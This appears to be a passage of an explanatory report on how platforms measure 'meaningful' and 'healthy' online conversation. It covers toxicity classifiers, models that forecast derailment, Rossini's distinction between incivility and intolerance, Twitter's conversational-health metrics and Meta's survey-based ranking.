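Raters can also misjudge dialect. Suppose a phrase is ordinary and inoffensive in one community's English but sounds aggressive to outsiders. If four in ten raters misread it, the classifier learns to give it a toxicity score of 0.4. A platform that hides everything above 0.3 would then silence people for the way they normally speak. Bao and colleagues caution that toxicity models can encode biases about social groups, and they used one only as a rough measure.

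Polite contempt produces the opposite error. An insult so coded that only one rater in ten recognises it scores 0.1, however certain that rater is and however many of the people it targets would recognise it. Classifiers do catch some contempt without rude words. Detoxify gives "Women are not as smart as men" a score of 0.63, but that sentence is more explicit than the hints Helen's neighbours make.

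Changing the threshold can't fix both kinds of error. In the table above, a threshold of 0.3 would hide comments in the reunion, the insults and the dispute, while 0.7 would hide comments only among the insults. No threshold would hide anything in Helen's thread without also hiding the reunion's banter.

Perspective API, the most widely known toxicity classifier, will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The service, run by Google's Jigsaw unit, dates from 2017, and its clients have included *The New York Times* and *Le Monde*. Jigsaw stopped taking usage requests in February and won't directly help clients move to another tool. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind.

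The closure also affects research. Bao and colleagues chose Perspective partly because others could replicate its scores, and Zhang and colleagues used it to find the conversations they studied. Nobody will be able to repeat those steps through the service after this year. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat the closure as a lesson about the infrastructure researchers depend on for measurement. An open-source classifier such as Detoxify avoids this particular risk, since researchers can keep and run their own copy.

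### Predicting that a conversation will turn nasty

A toxicity score describes comments that people have already written. Researchers also try to predict "derailment", the point where a civil conversation turns into personal attacks.

Zhang and colleagues began this work with the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss their articles. They collected 1,270 conversations and arranged them in pairs. In each pair, one conversation started politely and ended in an attack, and the other, from the same page, stayed civil. Their models were given only the first comment and first reply from each conversation and had to predict which of the two would end in an attack, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

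| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants' experience and anonymity | 51.2% |
| Positive and negative words | 55.4% |
| All words, ignoring their order | 56.7% |
| Perspective's toxicity scores | 60.5% |
| Politeness and type of opening | 61.6% |
| Toxicity, politeness and type of opening | 64.9% |
| Human volunteers | 72.0% |

Conversations that opened with thanks, a greeting or a hedge such as "I think" were more likely to stay civil. Direct questions and sentences starting with "you" were more common before an attack. The politeness features still had an accuracy of 67.4% when the attack came after the fourth comment, so they were useful for predicting more than imminent attacks.

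The volunteers' lead comes from a sample of just 100 pairs, and the comparison with toxicity scores isn't entirely fair because Perspective had helped to select the conversations. More importantly for a feed, the signs of trouble often came from one person. When the eventual attacker was the person who replied, the person who started the conversation wrote much like people whose conversations stayed civil. A platform that demoted the whole thread would penalise the person who started it for the attacker's behaviour.

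Later work used conversations from ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, tested 13 models on 19,578 conversations. Half of the conversations ended with a comment that moderators removed for being rude or hostile to another user. The models estimated the risk of such an ending after every comment and raised an alarm when it passed a threshold.

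The best model, Gemma2 9B, was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 62.8% for an older system, CRAFT. Only large language models got above 70%. Gemma2 flagged 76% of the conversations that derailed, on average about four comments before the attack, but it also wrongly flagged 34% of those that didn't.

False alarms matter even more when most conversations stay civil, unlike in a balanced test. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 in every 1,000 conversations derail. Gemma2 would correctly flag 38 of them and wrongly flag about 325 of the other 950, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. A feed that demoted every flagged thread would mostly demote civil conversations.

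Many of these false alarms resemble Omar's argument about cars. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) asked nine volunteers to read ChangeMyView conversations one comment at a time and raise an alarm when they expected an attack. In the second round, the volunteers were about as accurate as Gemma2 on the same 84 conversations. They raised false alarms in 15.6% of the civil conversations, compared with 36.2% for the model, but they missed more attacks.

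The volunteers seem to have recognised when an argument was about to cool down. The next comment lowered the tension after 61% of the model's alarms, but after only 24% of the volunteers' alarms. The volunteers weren't simply more cautious, since they tended to raise the alarm at a lower level of tension than the model did, as measured by the model's own estimate of the risk.

Kim and colleagues gave the model a similar ability. Before raising an alarm, their system generates ten possible next comments and estimates the risk after each one. If at least eight bring the risk back below the threshold, the system waits for the real comment. This cut false alarms from 34.3% to 26.7% without changing accuracy, but the share of attacks it caught also fell, from 76.1% to 68.4%. In the example with 50 derailments in 1,000 conversations, about one alarm in eight would now be correct.

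When the system waited instead of raising an alarm, the comments that followed often discussed what a word meant or used phrases such as "would argue that", which suggests how people calm an argument. After an alarm, the next comment was more likely to contain "people like you" or "you sound like".

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, also had a language model write several possible continuations of a conversation, and based the prediction on what most of them had in common. They report better results than earlier systems. But Kim and colleagues object that the system was tested just before the final comment, and nobody following a live conversation knows which comment will be the last. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) uses a different method for programmers' discussions on GitHub. A language model first summarises how a conversation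 has developed, then predicts whether it will derail.

Even with perfect accuracy, these models would miss Helen's thread, because its contempt is for people who aren't present. On Wikipedia the researchers counted attacks on someone else in the conversation, and on ChangeMyView they relied on a rule about hostility to other users. The models can help a moderator step in before a fight, which is their main intended use, but a low risk of derailment doesn't make a conversation good.

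### Predicting that a conversation will go well

Bao and colleagues tried to predict good outcomes instead. They combined their measures of prosocial behaviour into a single score, which agreed with the annotators slightly better than any one measure did (0.63). They then trained models on millions of Reddit conversations to estimate this score from the post and the first comment alone.

In the final test, a model compared two first comments under the same post and predicted which would lead to the more prosocial conversation. It was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 56.3% for people. The paper describes this as a 24% improvement, but that figure applies only to the margin above chance, which was 7.8 percentage points for the model and 6.3 for people. The test set contained about 340 pairs, so the model got about five more right than people did, too few to show that it is better.

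The model is weak partly because a first comment gives little indication of who will join the conversation next. A system that knew the final prosocial score of each conversation would have picked the right one 86.5% of the time, so most of the difficulty lies in predicting how a conversation will develop rather than in the score. The models did best in light-hearted communities, such as one for pictures of cute animals, and worst in ChangeMyView and two political forums, where a platform would need them most.

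The score also has a flaw that better prediction would not fix. It counts compliments, laughter, advice, thanks and long exchanges, and Helen and her neighbours could supply all of these while disparaging the new family. The score would go down only if the classifier recognised some of their comments as toxic.

### An experiment that hid toxic posts

Even a platform that could identify hostility reliably might hesitate to remove it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested how hiding hostile text affects engagement. In the summer of 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, who installed a browser extension without knowing its exact purpose. After two weeks of observation, the extension began hiding all posts and comments that scored above 0.3 for toxicity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for about half of the participants. It usually hid them in less than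 a second, and continued for six weeks.

The extension hid about 7% of what people would otherwise have seen. The table compares people whose toxic content disappeared with the control group.

| Outcome | Effect of hiding toxic content |
|---|---|
| Average toxicity of the text people saw | −73% |
| Time on Facebook | −9.2% |
| Time on YouTube | −6.8% |
| Time on Twitter | no significant change |
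| Advertisements on Facebook | −27% |
| Advertisements on Twitter | −6% |
| Time on 38 similar websites | +22% |
| Toxicity of users' own posts and comments on Facebook | −30% |
| Toxicity of users' own posts and comments on Twitter | −25% |

The changes in time were small in absolute terms. People spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.6 fewer on YouTube. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. Most of the lost time seems to have gone to competitors. The Twitter estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as Facebook's.

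Facebook showed people 23% fewer posts and comments, counting those that the extension then hid, so the hiding alone doesn't explain why they scrolled less. The estimates for the three platforms cover only desktop browsing, which participants said made up a little over half of their Facebook and Twitter use. The abstract that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised in May 2026 still reports the main findings on time spent and users' own toxicity.

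The fall in users' own toxicity suggests that hostility spreads. The extension never hid what participants wrote, so they must have changed their behaviour. The reason may simply be that people who don't see an insult can't reply with one of their own.

To find out why people would spend less time on a more pleasant site, the researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, although they earned nothing extra for doing so. The researchers think that toxic posts make people curious. Similarly, in a 2018 passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, Mark Zuckerberg said that people engage more with posts as the posts get closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like them.

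The survey also asked how much money people would want to read more posts of the same kind. There were signs that they wanted more money for hateful posts than for neutral ones, which suggests that reading hateful posts made them worse off. Swearing without hate hardly changed the amount, and people found a post with swearing more entertaining than a milder version. A toxicity classifier may give both kinds of post a high score, so a platform that hides everything above a threshold removes some posts that people are glad to see. Losing those posts may explain part of the drop in engagement, though the browser experiment didn't separate the two kinds.

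Other evidence on whether reducing hostile content lowers engagement is mixed. Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed with random posts for some users in an experiment with 8 million people on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, but overall use fell by 35%. Random posts are also less relevant and interesting, so the drop in use doesn't show that users missed the toxicity. Piccardi and colleagues found no drop in likes and shares on Twitter, but they moved hostile posts down the feed rather than hiding them. Likes and shares can also hold steady while time spent on the platform falls.

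The browser experiment tested a change that would probably fail a company's ordinary launch test. Time spent and advertisements seen fall within weeks, and some of the users' attention shifts to rivals. The benefits are harder for such a test to measure. When participants' comments became less toxic, the benefit went mostly to their readers, who were not in the study. If a platform hid toxic posts for everyone, each user would also see fewer hostile replies, but an experiment on 742 scattered individuals can't show how much that would affect whether users stay.

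## Competing definitions of meaningful and healthy interaction

The argument about banning cars was rude, but it ended with Omar changing his mind. A platform that hides toxic posts is trying to avoid that kind of rudeness. Whether a feed should promote such a thread depends on what the platform means by "meaningful" or "healthy", and people use each word in several ways.

### What "meaningful" can mean

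When Facebook promised more meaningful interactions in 2018, it mostly meant interactions between friends and relatives. On this definition, an exchange is meaningful if it strengthens close ties. To measure that, a platform would have to ask people how close they feel before and after they talk, or look for later effects such as visits and favours, most of which happen offline. The multipliers in Facebook's formula were based on how close two people already were, rather than on whether an exchange brought them closer, so exchanges between two friends who were slowly falling out over politics would still have earned more points than exchanges between strangers.

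The school reunion and the condolences to Ruth probably strengthen ties. The gossip about the new family probably does too, because a shared dislike can bring neighbours together. The strangers who trade insults don't grow closer, and neither do Omar and his opponent, who never meet again.

Under a second definition, an exchange is meaningful if it improves the well-being of the people in it. Improving well-being was Facebook's public reason for the 2018 change. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) also lists well-being among the values such systems should serve, but warns that society may suffer if a system considers only the well-being of individuals. Measuring well-being means asking people about their mood, loneliness or satisfaction with life, and comparing randomly chosen groups over months, because a lasting change can't be traced to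 a single comment. The timing of the questions also matters. The condolences may comfort Ruth and also make her cry, so asking about her mood that evening could give the wrong answer.

Under the third definition, an interaction is meaningful or healthy if the participants endorse it on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly treat the reflective self's preferences as a person's real ones. A platform would have to ask each participant later whether they were glad the conversation had happened. Omar might say no on the night of the argument and yes a week later. Helen and her neighbours would say yes, but perhaps not if they learned that the family had read every word. The answer depends on when the platform asks, whom it asks and what they know by then.

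### What "healthy" can mean

A healthy conversation most often means a civil one. The Engaging News Project, in a white paper on online discussion, distinguishes civility as politeness from civility as the enrichment of democracy, and points out that a lively debate can be impolite and still serve democracy. Platforms mostly measure politeness, using toxicity classifiers. By tone alone, the gossip and the condolences are civil, while the insults and the argument about cars are not. Whether the reunion is rated civil depends on whether the measure counts friendly banter as civil.

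Political theorists often use a more demanding standard, good deliberation, in which people settle problems by exchanging arguments. Rossini's *Beyond Incivility* lists the criteria usually traced to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas: inclusion, reasoned justification, reflexivity, respect, equality and autonomy. Applying them would mean checking whether people give reasons, answer each other's arguments and correct themselves. The argument about cars comes closest to meeting this standard, although it lacks respect. Helen's thread fails because nobody speaks for the family. The reunion and the condolences have no disputed question to settle, so a feed that ranked everything by the quality of deliberation would put the news that Ruth's father had died near the bottom.

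Finally, health can be a property of a whole community. Cortico's *Measuring the Health of Our Public Conversations* (2018) proposed four indicators of this kind, building on work at the MIT Media Lab. Cortico, a non-profit, meant them for the American public sphere as a whole, including talk radio and television:

- Shared attention: do people talk about the same things?
- Shared reality: do they use the same facts?
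- Variety: do they meet different opinions that are grounded in shared reality?
- Receptivity: are they open and civil, and do they listen to different opinions?

Cortico's statement gives no formulas, but a simple measure of shared attention could be the overlap between the topics two groups post about. Suppose one group devotes 60% of its posts to housing and 40% to schools, and another devotes 20% to housing and 80% to schools. They have 20% in common on housing and 40% on schools, so the overlap is 60%. If a platform showed everyone the same celebrity scandal and both groups posted only about that, the overlap would rise to 100%.

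No single thread can pass or fail these tests. A town where everyone talked like Helen's neighbours would do well on shared attention but badly on variety and on listening to different opinions. It would also do well on shared reality, which measures whether people use the same facts, not whether those facts are true.

### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies each definition to the five threads, counting only the people who took part.

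| Definition | A: reunion | B: insults | C: dispute | D: gossip | E: condolences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthens close ties | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Improves well-being | yes | probably not | unclear | yes | probably |
| Endorsed on reflection | yes | unclear | probably | yes | yes |
| Civil in tone | depends on context | no | no | yes | yes |
| Good deliberation | doesn't apply | no | mostly | no | doesn't apply |
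| Healthy community | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |

The insults do badly under every definition that produces a result for them, so a platform can demote them without deciding which definition is right. Choosing between the dispute and the gossip is harder. Helen's gossip thread satisfies four definitions and Omar's dispute only two, so a designer who simply counted would rank the gossip higher.

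That result depends on leaving out the family. Stray and colleagues use "stakeholders" to mean everyone affected by a system's design, including people who don't use the system. If the family's feelings count, the gossip no longer clearly improves well-being, and not everyone affected would endorse it.

### Active and passive use

The argument for well-being as a standard rests partly on a claimed difference between active use of social media, which means writing to people or responding to them, and passive use, which means reading or watching without joining in. Facebook relied on this contrast in 2018, and Hagey and Horwitz report that Zuckerberg applied it to video in particular.

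The correlations that Facebook's researchers cited in 2017 are a weak basis for a ranking formula. Lonely people may write less only because they have fewer friends to write to. Suppose that posting has no effect on anyone, and that a platform has 100 contented users and 100 lonely ones. If 60 of the contented users and 30 of the lonely ones post something in a given week, two-thirds of those who post will still be contented, compared with 36% of those who only read.

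The categories of active and passive use also group together things that have little in common. Trading insults with a stranger counts as active use. When Ruth reads what her cousins write about her father and doesn't reply, that counts as passive use, even though the thread may have helped her more than any other.

Facebook's holdout survey, which found no gain in well-being, is stronger evidence because it was an experiment. But it tested the ranking change, not active use itself. If switching from passive to active use raised a person's well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, and the new ranking led one user in 20 to switch, the average gain would be 0.01 standard deviations, about half of what the survey could reliably detect. So active use may help some people even though rewarding it in a feed produced no measurable gain.

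Stray and colleagues describe the findings on social media and adolescent well-being as mixed, with signs of both positive and negative effects. The claim that talking to close friends reduces loneliness is more plausible than the claim that commenting in general does.

### Incivility and intolerance

Rossini objects to civility as a standard because it concerns how people speak rather than what they say. She calls a comment uncivil if removing some feature, such as a swear word or an insult, would make it civil without changing its substance. She calls a comment intolerant if it derogates or threatens people because of characteristics such as race, religion or sexuality, or would deny them their rights. One of her examples is the view that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote, which someone can express politely.

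To test the distinction, Rossini took 157 political news stories that a large Brazilian news portal had shared on Facebook in 2015. Two coders classified 12,330 comments on them, some from Facebook and some from the news sites themselves. They found that 37.8% of the comments were uncivil and 7.8% intolerant. Nearly half of the intolerant comments (48%) were civil in tone. Those percentages give roughly these numbers of comments:

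| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| **Civil** | 7,210 | 460 |
| **Uncivil** | 4,160 | 500 |

A filter that removed every uncivil comment and nothing else would delete about 4,660 comments, almost nine in ten of them tolerant. It would leave 460 intolerant comments, including any that resembled the ones in Helen's thread. Uncivil comments were more likely to be intolerant than civil ones (about 11% compared with 6%), but the difference is far too small to use one trait as a proxy for the other.

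Rossini also found incivility where people were arguing in earnest. Comments that expressed disagreement had about 30% higher odds of being uncivil, and uncivil comments had about 61% higher odds of giving reasons for their opinions. The second result may be partly due to length, since long comments have more room for both a reason and an insult. The coders also didn't judge whether the reasons were any good. People were less often uncivil when replying directly to someone, so much of the rudeness may have been about politicians rather than other commenters.

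Rossini's evidence on intolerance is less clear. She concludes that it tends to appear in homogeneous discussions, where nobody objects. But she had predicted that it would be rarer in comments that expressed disagreement, and she found no significant relationship. The news sites' moderators had also probably removed some of the worst comments before she collected them.

Anger can help people with a grievance. A tenant who writes "three bloody weeks without heating and the council does nothing" is uncivil by Rossini's test, while the council's courteous reply that it has "noted her concerns" is not. Rossini cites research in which incivility drew attention to arguments, helped people remember them and increased their interest in politics. She also cites scholars who argue that people in power call protesters uncivil to dismiss them. A feed that demoted the tenant's post for its tone would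 favour whichever side found it easier to stay calm.

### People whom hostility drives away

Defenders of civility can reply that hostility affects who speaks. Rossini herself cites work by Emily Sydnor in which incivility mobilised people who enjoy heated debate but had the opposite effect on people who avoid conflict. A study of comments can't include what people who stayed silent would have written.

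Suppose a forum has 100 members who each write two comments a week. The forum turns hostile, and 40 members leave. The other 60 get drawn into quarrels and now write four comments a week each. The weekly total rises from 200 to 240, so a platform that counts comments records a 20% gain, even though the forum has lost 40% of its members.

Rudeness can also make an argument less persuasive. *Study highlights how incivility can backfire in online political discussions* (Dolan, 2019) reports research in which people disregarded well-reasoned arguments when the person making them seemed disrespectful. The tenant may get more attention by swearing but persuade fewer people.

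Labeling comments one at a time misses the effect of repetition. If 200 strangers each send a woman one mildly rude reply, every reply is uncivil but tolerant, and by Rossini's standard none is a serious threat to democracy. Together they may well make her stop posting. To protect her, a platform would have to measure the total hostility each person receives, however mild each reply is. The tenant could still swear at the council, since the council can cope with one angry post. This approach would be harder to apply if hundreds of tenants attacked a junior official by name, because their grievance and the harm to her would both be real.

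### Twitter's attempt to measure conversational health

On 1 March 2018, Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, committed the company to measuring healthy interaction with a "rigorous and independently vetted set of metrics" (quoted in The Next Web) and to publishing the results. He pointed to Cortico's four indicators but acknowledged that Twitter didn't know whether they were the best ones (Fortune, 2018).

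Twitter invited researchers to propose measures and received more than 230 submissions. Its *Measuring healthy conversation*, published that July, announced the two winning teams. One, led from the University of Oxford, started from the finding that contact between people of different backgrounds can reduce prejudice. It planned to detect language that expresses positive sentiment and cooperative emotion, and reasoning that considers several perspectives. The other team, led by the political scientist Rebekah Tromble, included Rossini and adopted Rossini's distinction.

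*Twitter Healthy Conversations*, a project page by MilaNLP, one of the research groups involved, defines the four measures that Tromble's team proposed: mutual recognition, diversity of perspectives, incivility and intolerance. Mutual recognition is the extent to which people on opposing sides acknowledge and engage with each other's claims. Diversity of perspectives covers the range of claims on the platform and how likely users are to come across unfamiliar ones.

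In *Twitter hires social scientists to help figure out our conversation problem* (Wood, 2019), Tromble said the measures would describe whole conversations on a topic and couldn't identify individual tweets for removal. They were closer to a monitoring tool than to a ranking formula. She also said that encountering a wider range of views made some people hold their own more firmly, which might draw them into politics or increase polarisation. More diversity was therefore not always healthier. As outsiders, the researchers did not know how Twitter planned to use the results.

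By February 2019, Dorsey had changed how he described the goal. According to the blog post *Conversation health*, he now explained receptivity in terms of how "toxic" a conversation was and how likely people were to walk away from it. Cortico had also asked whether people were listening to different opinions. Toxicity is much easier to score than listening, and Helen's thread would score well under Dorsey's new description.

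The grant ran from 2019 to 2021, according to Bocconi University's *Devising Metrics for Assessing Echo Chambers, Incivility, and Intolerance on Twitter*. It led to a paper on diversity of viewpoints, *Beyond Digital “Echo Chambers”* (Hada, Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues, 2022), which analysed 404 Twitter conversations about immigration and, for comparison, 1,756 about daylight saving time. A language model labelled each tweet as critical of immigration (or of changing the clocks), supportive of it, on topic but making no claim, or irrelevant.

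The researchers adapted two measures from work on news recommendation. Fragmentation asks whether the people in a conversation met the same views as each other. For each user, it lists how often they met each kind of view and compares that list with everyone else's:

fragmentation = 1 − average similarity to the other users' lists

A score of 0 means that everyone met the same mixture of views. That happens in an echo chamber, but it also happens if everybody hears both sides equally. Hada and colleagues therefore use it together with representation, which measures how far the mix of views in one conversation differs from the mix in all conversations on the topic:

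difference = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is a view's share of the conversation and q is its share overall. The researchers then divide by the largest difference they found, so that scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose 90% of all claims about immigration are critical. Before this scaling, a conversation with only critical claims differs from the overall mix by 0.11, and one with an even split differs by 0.51. The even split differs more because the measure compares each conversation with what is typical, not with an ideal of balance.

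The clearest findings are about who replies to whom. The table includes only tweets that made a claim, and the first row follows from the shares of critical and supportive tweets in the data.

| | Immigration | Daylight saving time |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that were critical | 66% | 57% |
| Replies to critical claims that were also critical | 77% | 62% |
| Replies to supportive claims that were critical | 51% | 38% |

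Hada and colleagues conclude that critics of immigration largely talk in echo chambers, while its supporters regularly meet resistance, and that this pattern is stronger than for daylight saving time. But there were also more critics in the immigration discussion, so everyone was more likely to hear from them. On immigration, a reply to a critic was 26 percentage points more likely to be critical than a reply to a supporter, compared with 24 points on daylight saving time. By this measure, people sorted themselves by opinion almost as much on daylight saving time as on immigration.

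Deleted or private tweets left 63% of the immigration conversations in disconnected pieces. About three in ten of the tweets the model labelled as supportive of immigration did not support it.

Twitter does not appear to have published a health score or ranked its feed by any of the four measures, and the outcome of the Oxford project is unclear. *Post-Post-API Age* notes that in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced it would end academics' free access to the data service that Hada and colleagues had used to reconstruct the conversations they studied. The takeover also interrupted a separate internal project to help troubled users, according to Platformer's *How a Twitter plan to counter extremism fell apart*.

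Outside researchers have continued to measure tone. A 2025 study by Koo, Lukito and colleagues, listed by the Social Science Research Council, examined 323,440 tweets about LGBTQIA+ people and found small increases in toxicity, insults and threats in the three months after the takeover. The study can't show whether people on opposing sides listened to each other less.

### Who decides

Dorsey wanted the measurement of health to be "open and defined by third parties (not by us)", according to a post quoted by NDTV. Twitter's call for proposals had described health in terms of "more healthy debate" and left the researchers to define healthy debate. But Twitter chose the researchers, and it alone would decide what to do with their measures. A company also has a commercial interest in the definition, because it doesn't have to choose between health and growth if "healthy" means whatever keeps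 people coming back.

Letting each user decide avoids imposing one standard on everyone. People who enjoy fierce arguments could have them while others avoid them. But users can choose things that harm them. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that infers that someone has an eating disorder should refuse her request for dieting videos, if research shows that such videos make the illness worse. Helen's personal settings also would not help the family.

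Communities can set rules that suit their purpose, as the Reddit forum ChangeMyView does. This works better for a forum with a known purpose than for a feed that mixes posts from relatives, newspapers and strangers. It also leaves the decision to existing members, who may see nothing wrong with their own conversation. One response, called bridging, is to look for agreement between groups that usually disagree.

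A regulator could represent people outside the conversation, but a government that defines healthy speech may label its critics' speech unhealthy. It is safer for the government to make platforms open to inspection. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires very large platforms to give researchers access to data, which lets outsiders test a company's claims without the state deciding what counts as healthy.

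Some people will suspect a political motive whoever defines "healthy" interaction. Brad Parscale, who ran the digital side of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a "cover word" for reducing the spread of conservative and pro-Trump videos. Traffic figures partly support his charge, but they can't show whether Facebook intended to hurt conservatives. In the first half of 2018, the right-wing site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic while ABC News lost 12%. But Topix, a site known for local community forums, lost 53%, and Parscale dated the decline in political videos to mid-2017, before Facebook introduced its new measure.

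Tromble's team met similar suspicion. In EdSurge's *Twitter Is Funding Research Into Online Civility* (2018), Rossini said some people wrongly believed the researchers were building "monitoring algorithms". Tromble expected others to use the findings for political ends and promised to publish all of them.

A definition can involve a political judgement even if nobody intends to favour a side. In the immigration study, supporters of immigration received an almost even mix of agreeing and disagreeing replies. This was the healthiest pattern in the data if variety is the standard, but Hada and colleagues found it worrying because people who constantly have to defend themselves may fall silent. Both readings are reasonable and fit the 51% figure. Choosing between them means deciding how much opposition people should have to put up with, and whether that depends on the subject.

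A platform that rules out only clearly harmful content must still decide what to favour among the rest. Stray and colleagues point out that a news service which excludes false stories still has to choose among the true ones. Even showing the newest posts first favours whoever posts most often.

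## Asking users through surveys and controls

A platform can ask its users which interactions are "meaningful" or "healthy" instead of deciding by itself. It can survey some of them about a particular post (an item-level survey) or about their overall experience (a user-level survey). It can also give everyone controls, which are settings and buttons that directly change what a person sees. The Knight-Georgetown Institute classes surveys and controls as deliberate and clear signals, unlike clicks. But few people answer surveys or change settings, so a platform has to generalize from a small number of responses.

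### From a few answers to a prediction for everyone

By 2015 Facebook was asking thousands of people a day about its feed. According to Facebook's *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015), some of them chose which of two stories they would rather see, and staff checked whether the feed would have ranked that story higher. Platforms have since begun to use survey answers in ranking. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop were using surveys about individual items.

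Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, describe the method in detail. They work at Meta and tested it on the video recommendations of a large platform that they don't name. It has five steps:

1. The platform picks videos at random and shows a question straight after them, even if the user skipped the video.
2. The user chooses one of five answers or dismisses the question.
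3. Analysts give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond.
4. A model learns to predict, from data the platform already holds, whether a particular user would answer favourably about a particular video.
5. The ranking formula uses that prediction for every user and every video.

Random selection matters because a small share of users often accounts for most likes and comments, so engagement data mostly describes their tastes.

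The weighting in step 3 corrects for some of the difference between people who answer and people who don't. Suppose 1,000 frequent users and 1,000 occasional users are asked whether a video was worth their time, and 200 of the frequent users and 50 of the occasional users answer. If 80% of the frequent users who answer and 40% of the occasional users who answer say yes, the raw average is 72%. Counting each occasional user's answer four times lowers the average to 60%. That figure is right if the people who answered resemble the others in their group, but it is still too high if the most irritated people in both groups close the question unread. Bakhshi and colleagues weight answers by characteristics such as age, region and activity, none of which directly measures irritation.

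In step 5, the system adjusts the ordinary ranking score:

final score = base score + boost − demotion

boost = α if p is above 0.76, otherwise 0

demotion = β × (0.38 − p) if p is below 0.38, otherwise 0

Here p is the predicted probability of a favourable answer, and α and β set the strength of the adjustments. If α were 0.05 and β were 0.5, a video with p = 0.8 would gain 0.05, one with p = 0.6 would keep its score, and one with p = 0.2 would lose 0.09. The researchers chose the upper threshold so that 80% of the boosted videos would get a favourable answer. They accepted 60% accuracy for demotions, so about four in ten demoted videos don't deserve demotion by the users' own standard.

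The model's inputs include the platform's existing predictions of likes and other actions, so the platform is largely using the survey to learn how to weight signals it already had. This is a better basis for weights than guesswork, but a friendly thread and a hostile one that produce the same inputs still get the same prediction.

### Which notion of value a question captures

| Question | What it measures |
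|---|---|
| Was this worth your time? | The viewer's judgement afterwards |
| To what extent does this match your interests? | Fit with the viewer's tastes |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | The viewer's expected future use |
| Do you want to see more or fewer posts like this? | Stated preference about the future feed |
| Is this kind of post good for the world? | Effects on everyone, as the viewer sees them |
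| Was this comment high or low quality? | The standard of one contribution to a discussion |

A friend of Ruth's may find the news that Ruth's father has died well worth her time without wanting more posts like it. Helen's neighbours would say the gossip was worth their time and ask for more. The "good for the world" question might prompt them to think of the family, but the platform would still be surveying the neighbours rather than the family.

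The question about comments comes closest to measuring a conversation. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2019 Facebook documents reporting that better-rated comments had less bullying and incivility and were more likely to receive Love reactions. Models trained on the answers reportedly also worked well in languages other than English.

Bakhshi and colleagues compared the first three questions in the table, using between 58,000 and 77,000 answers to each from 18 countries. They added the answers to a model that predicted whether a user would come back the next day. The answers about returning raised the model's accuracy from 78% to 83%, while the answers about interests and time made no significant difference.

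The "worth your time" question may measure something other than whether people will return, even though a company that wants retention will conclude that it is the weaker question. People can return for posts that they don't think are worth their time, as in Cunningham and colleagues' account of content that comes close to breaking the rules. Researchers can't identify such cases by asking about returning, because someone who expects to be back tomorrow against her better judgement should truthfully answer "very likely".

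### What a correlation of 0.2 allows

One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, though some models did better. At that correlation, the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in the answers. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the post with the higher prediction in a random pair gets the better answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

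A weak prediction becomes more useful over many posts. Posts in the top tenth of predictions would get answers about 0.35 standard deviations better than average. The table compares a group of these posts with a random group of the same size.

| Posts in each group | Chance that the top-tenth group gets the better average answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 50 | 96% |
| 100 | 99% |

Averaging over many posts reduces a model's errors only if they are independent and cancel out. Several platforms found that the same model performed differently on different subjects, such as cats and politics. If it consistently overrates angry political posts, showing people more of them won't correct the error.

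However, the correlation of 0.2 may understate how well the models predict people's opinions, because the survey answers are noisy too. If people rated the same post twice and their two answers correlated at only 0.5, a correlation of 0.2 with one answer would imply a correlation of about 0.28 with their settled opinion.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether a short video matches a user's interests. The model was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for Meta's previous rule. Of the videos it picked out, 63.2% were real matches, up from 48.3%, and it found 66.1% of all matches, up from 45.4%. These figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the survey were matches. Always guessing "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule, but would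 have found none of the matches.

### Effects on live feeds

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of whether users would say a post was "worth your time" to its ranking of political content. Views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This result is encouraging because the survey question doesn't mention accuracy. But the test was too short to show whether publishers would learn to make misleading posts that people considered worth their time.

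Facebook also trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world", so it could demote them. The New York Times' *Roiled by Election, Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* reports that early tests made objectionable content less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tested a modified version, and an internal summary cited the lost visits as the reason for trying a different approach.

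Meta found no such conflict in its newer tests. When it used its model of interests on Reels in tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The better ratings are weak evidence that users gained, because Meta had trained the model to predict answers to the same question. A ranking that targets those answers should improve them even if the question is a poor one.

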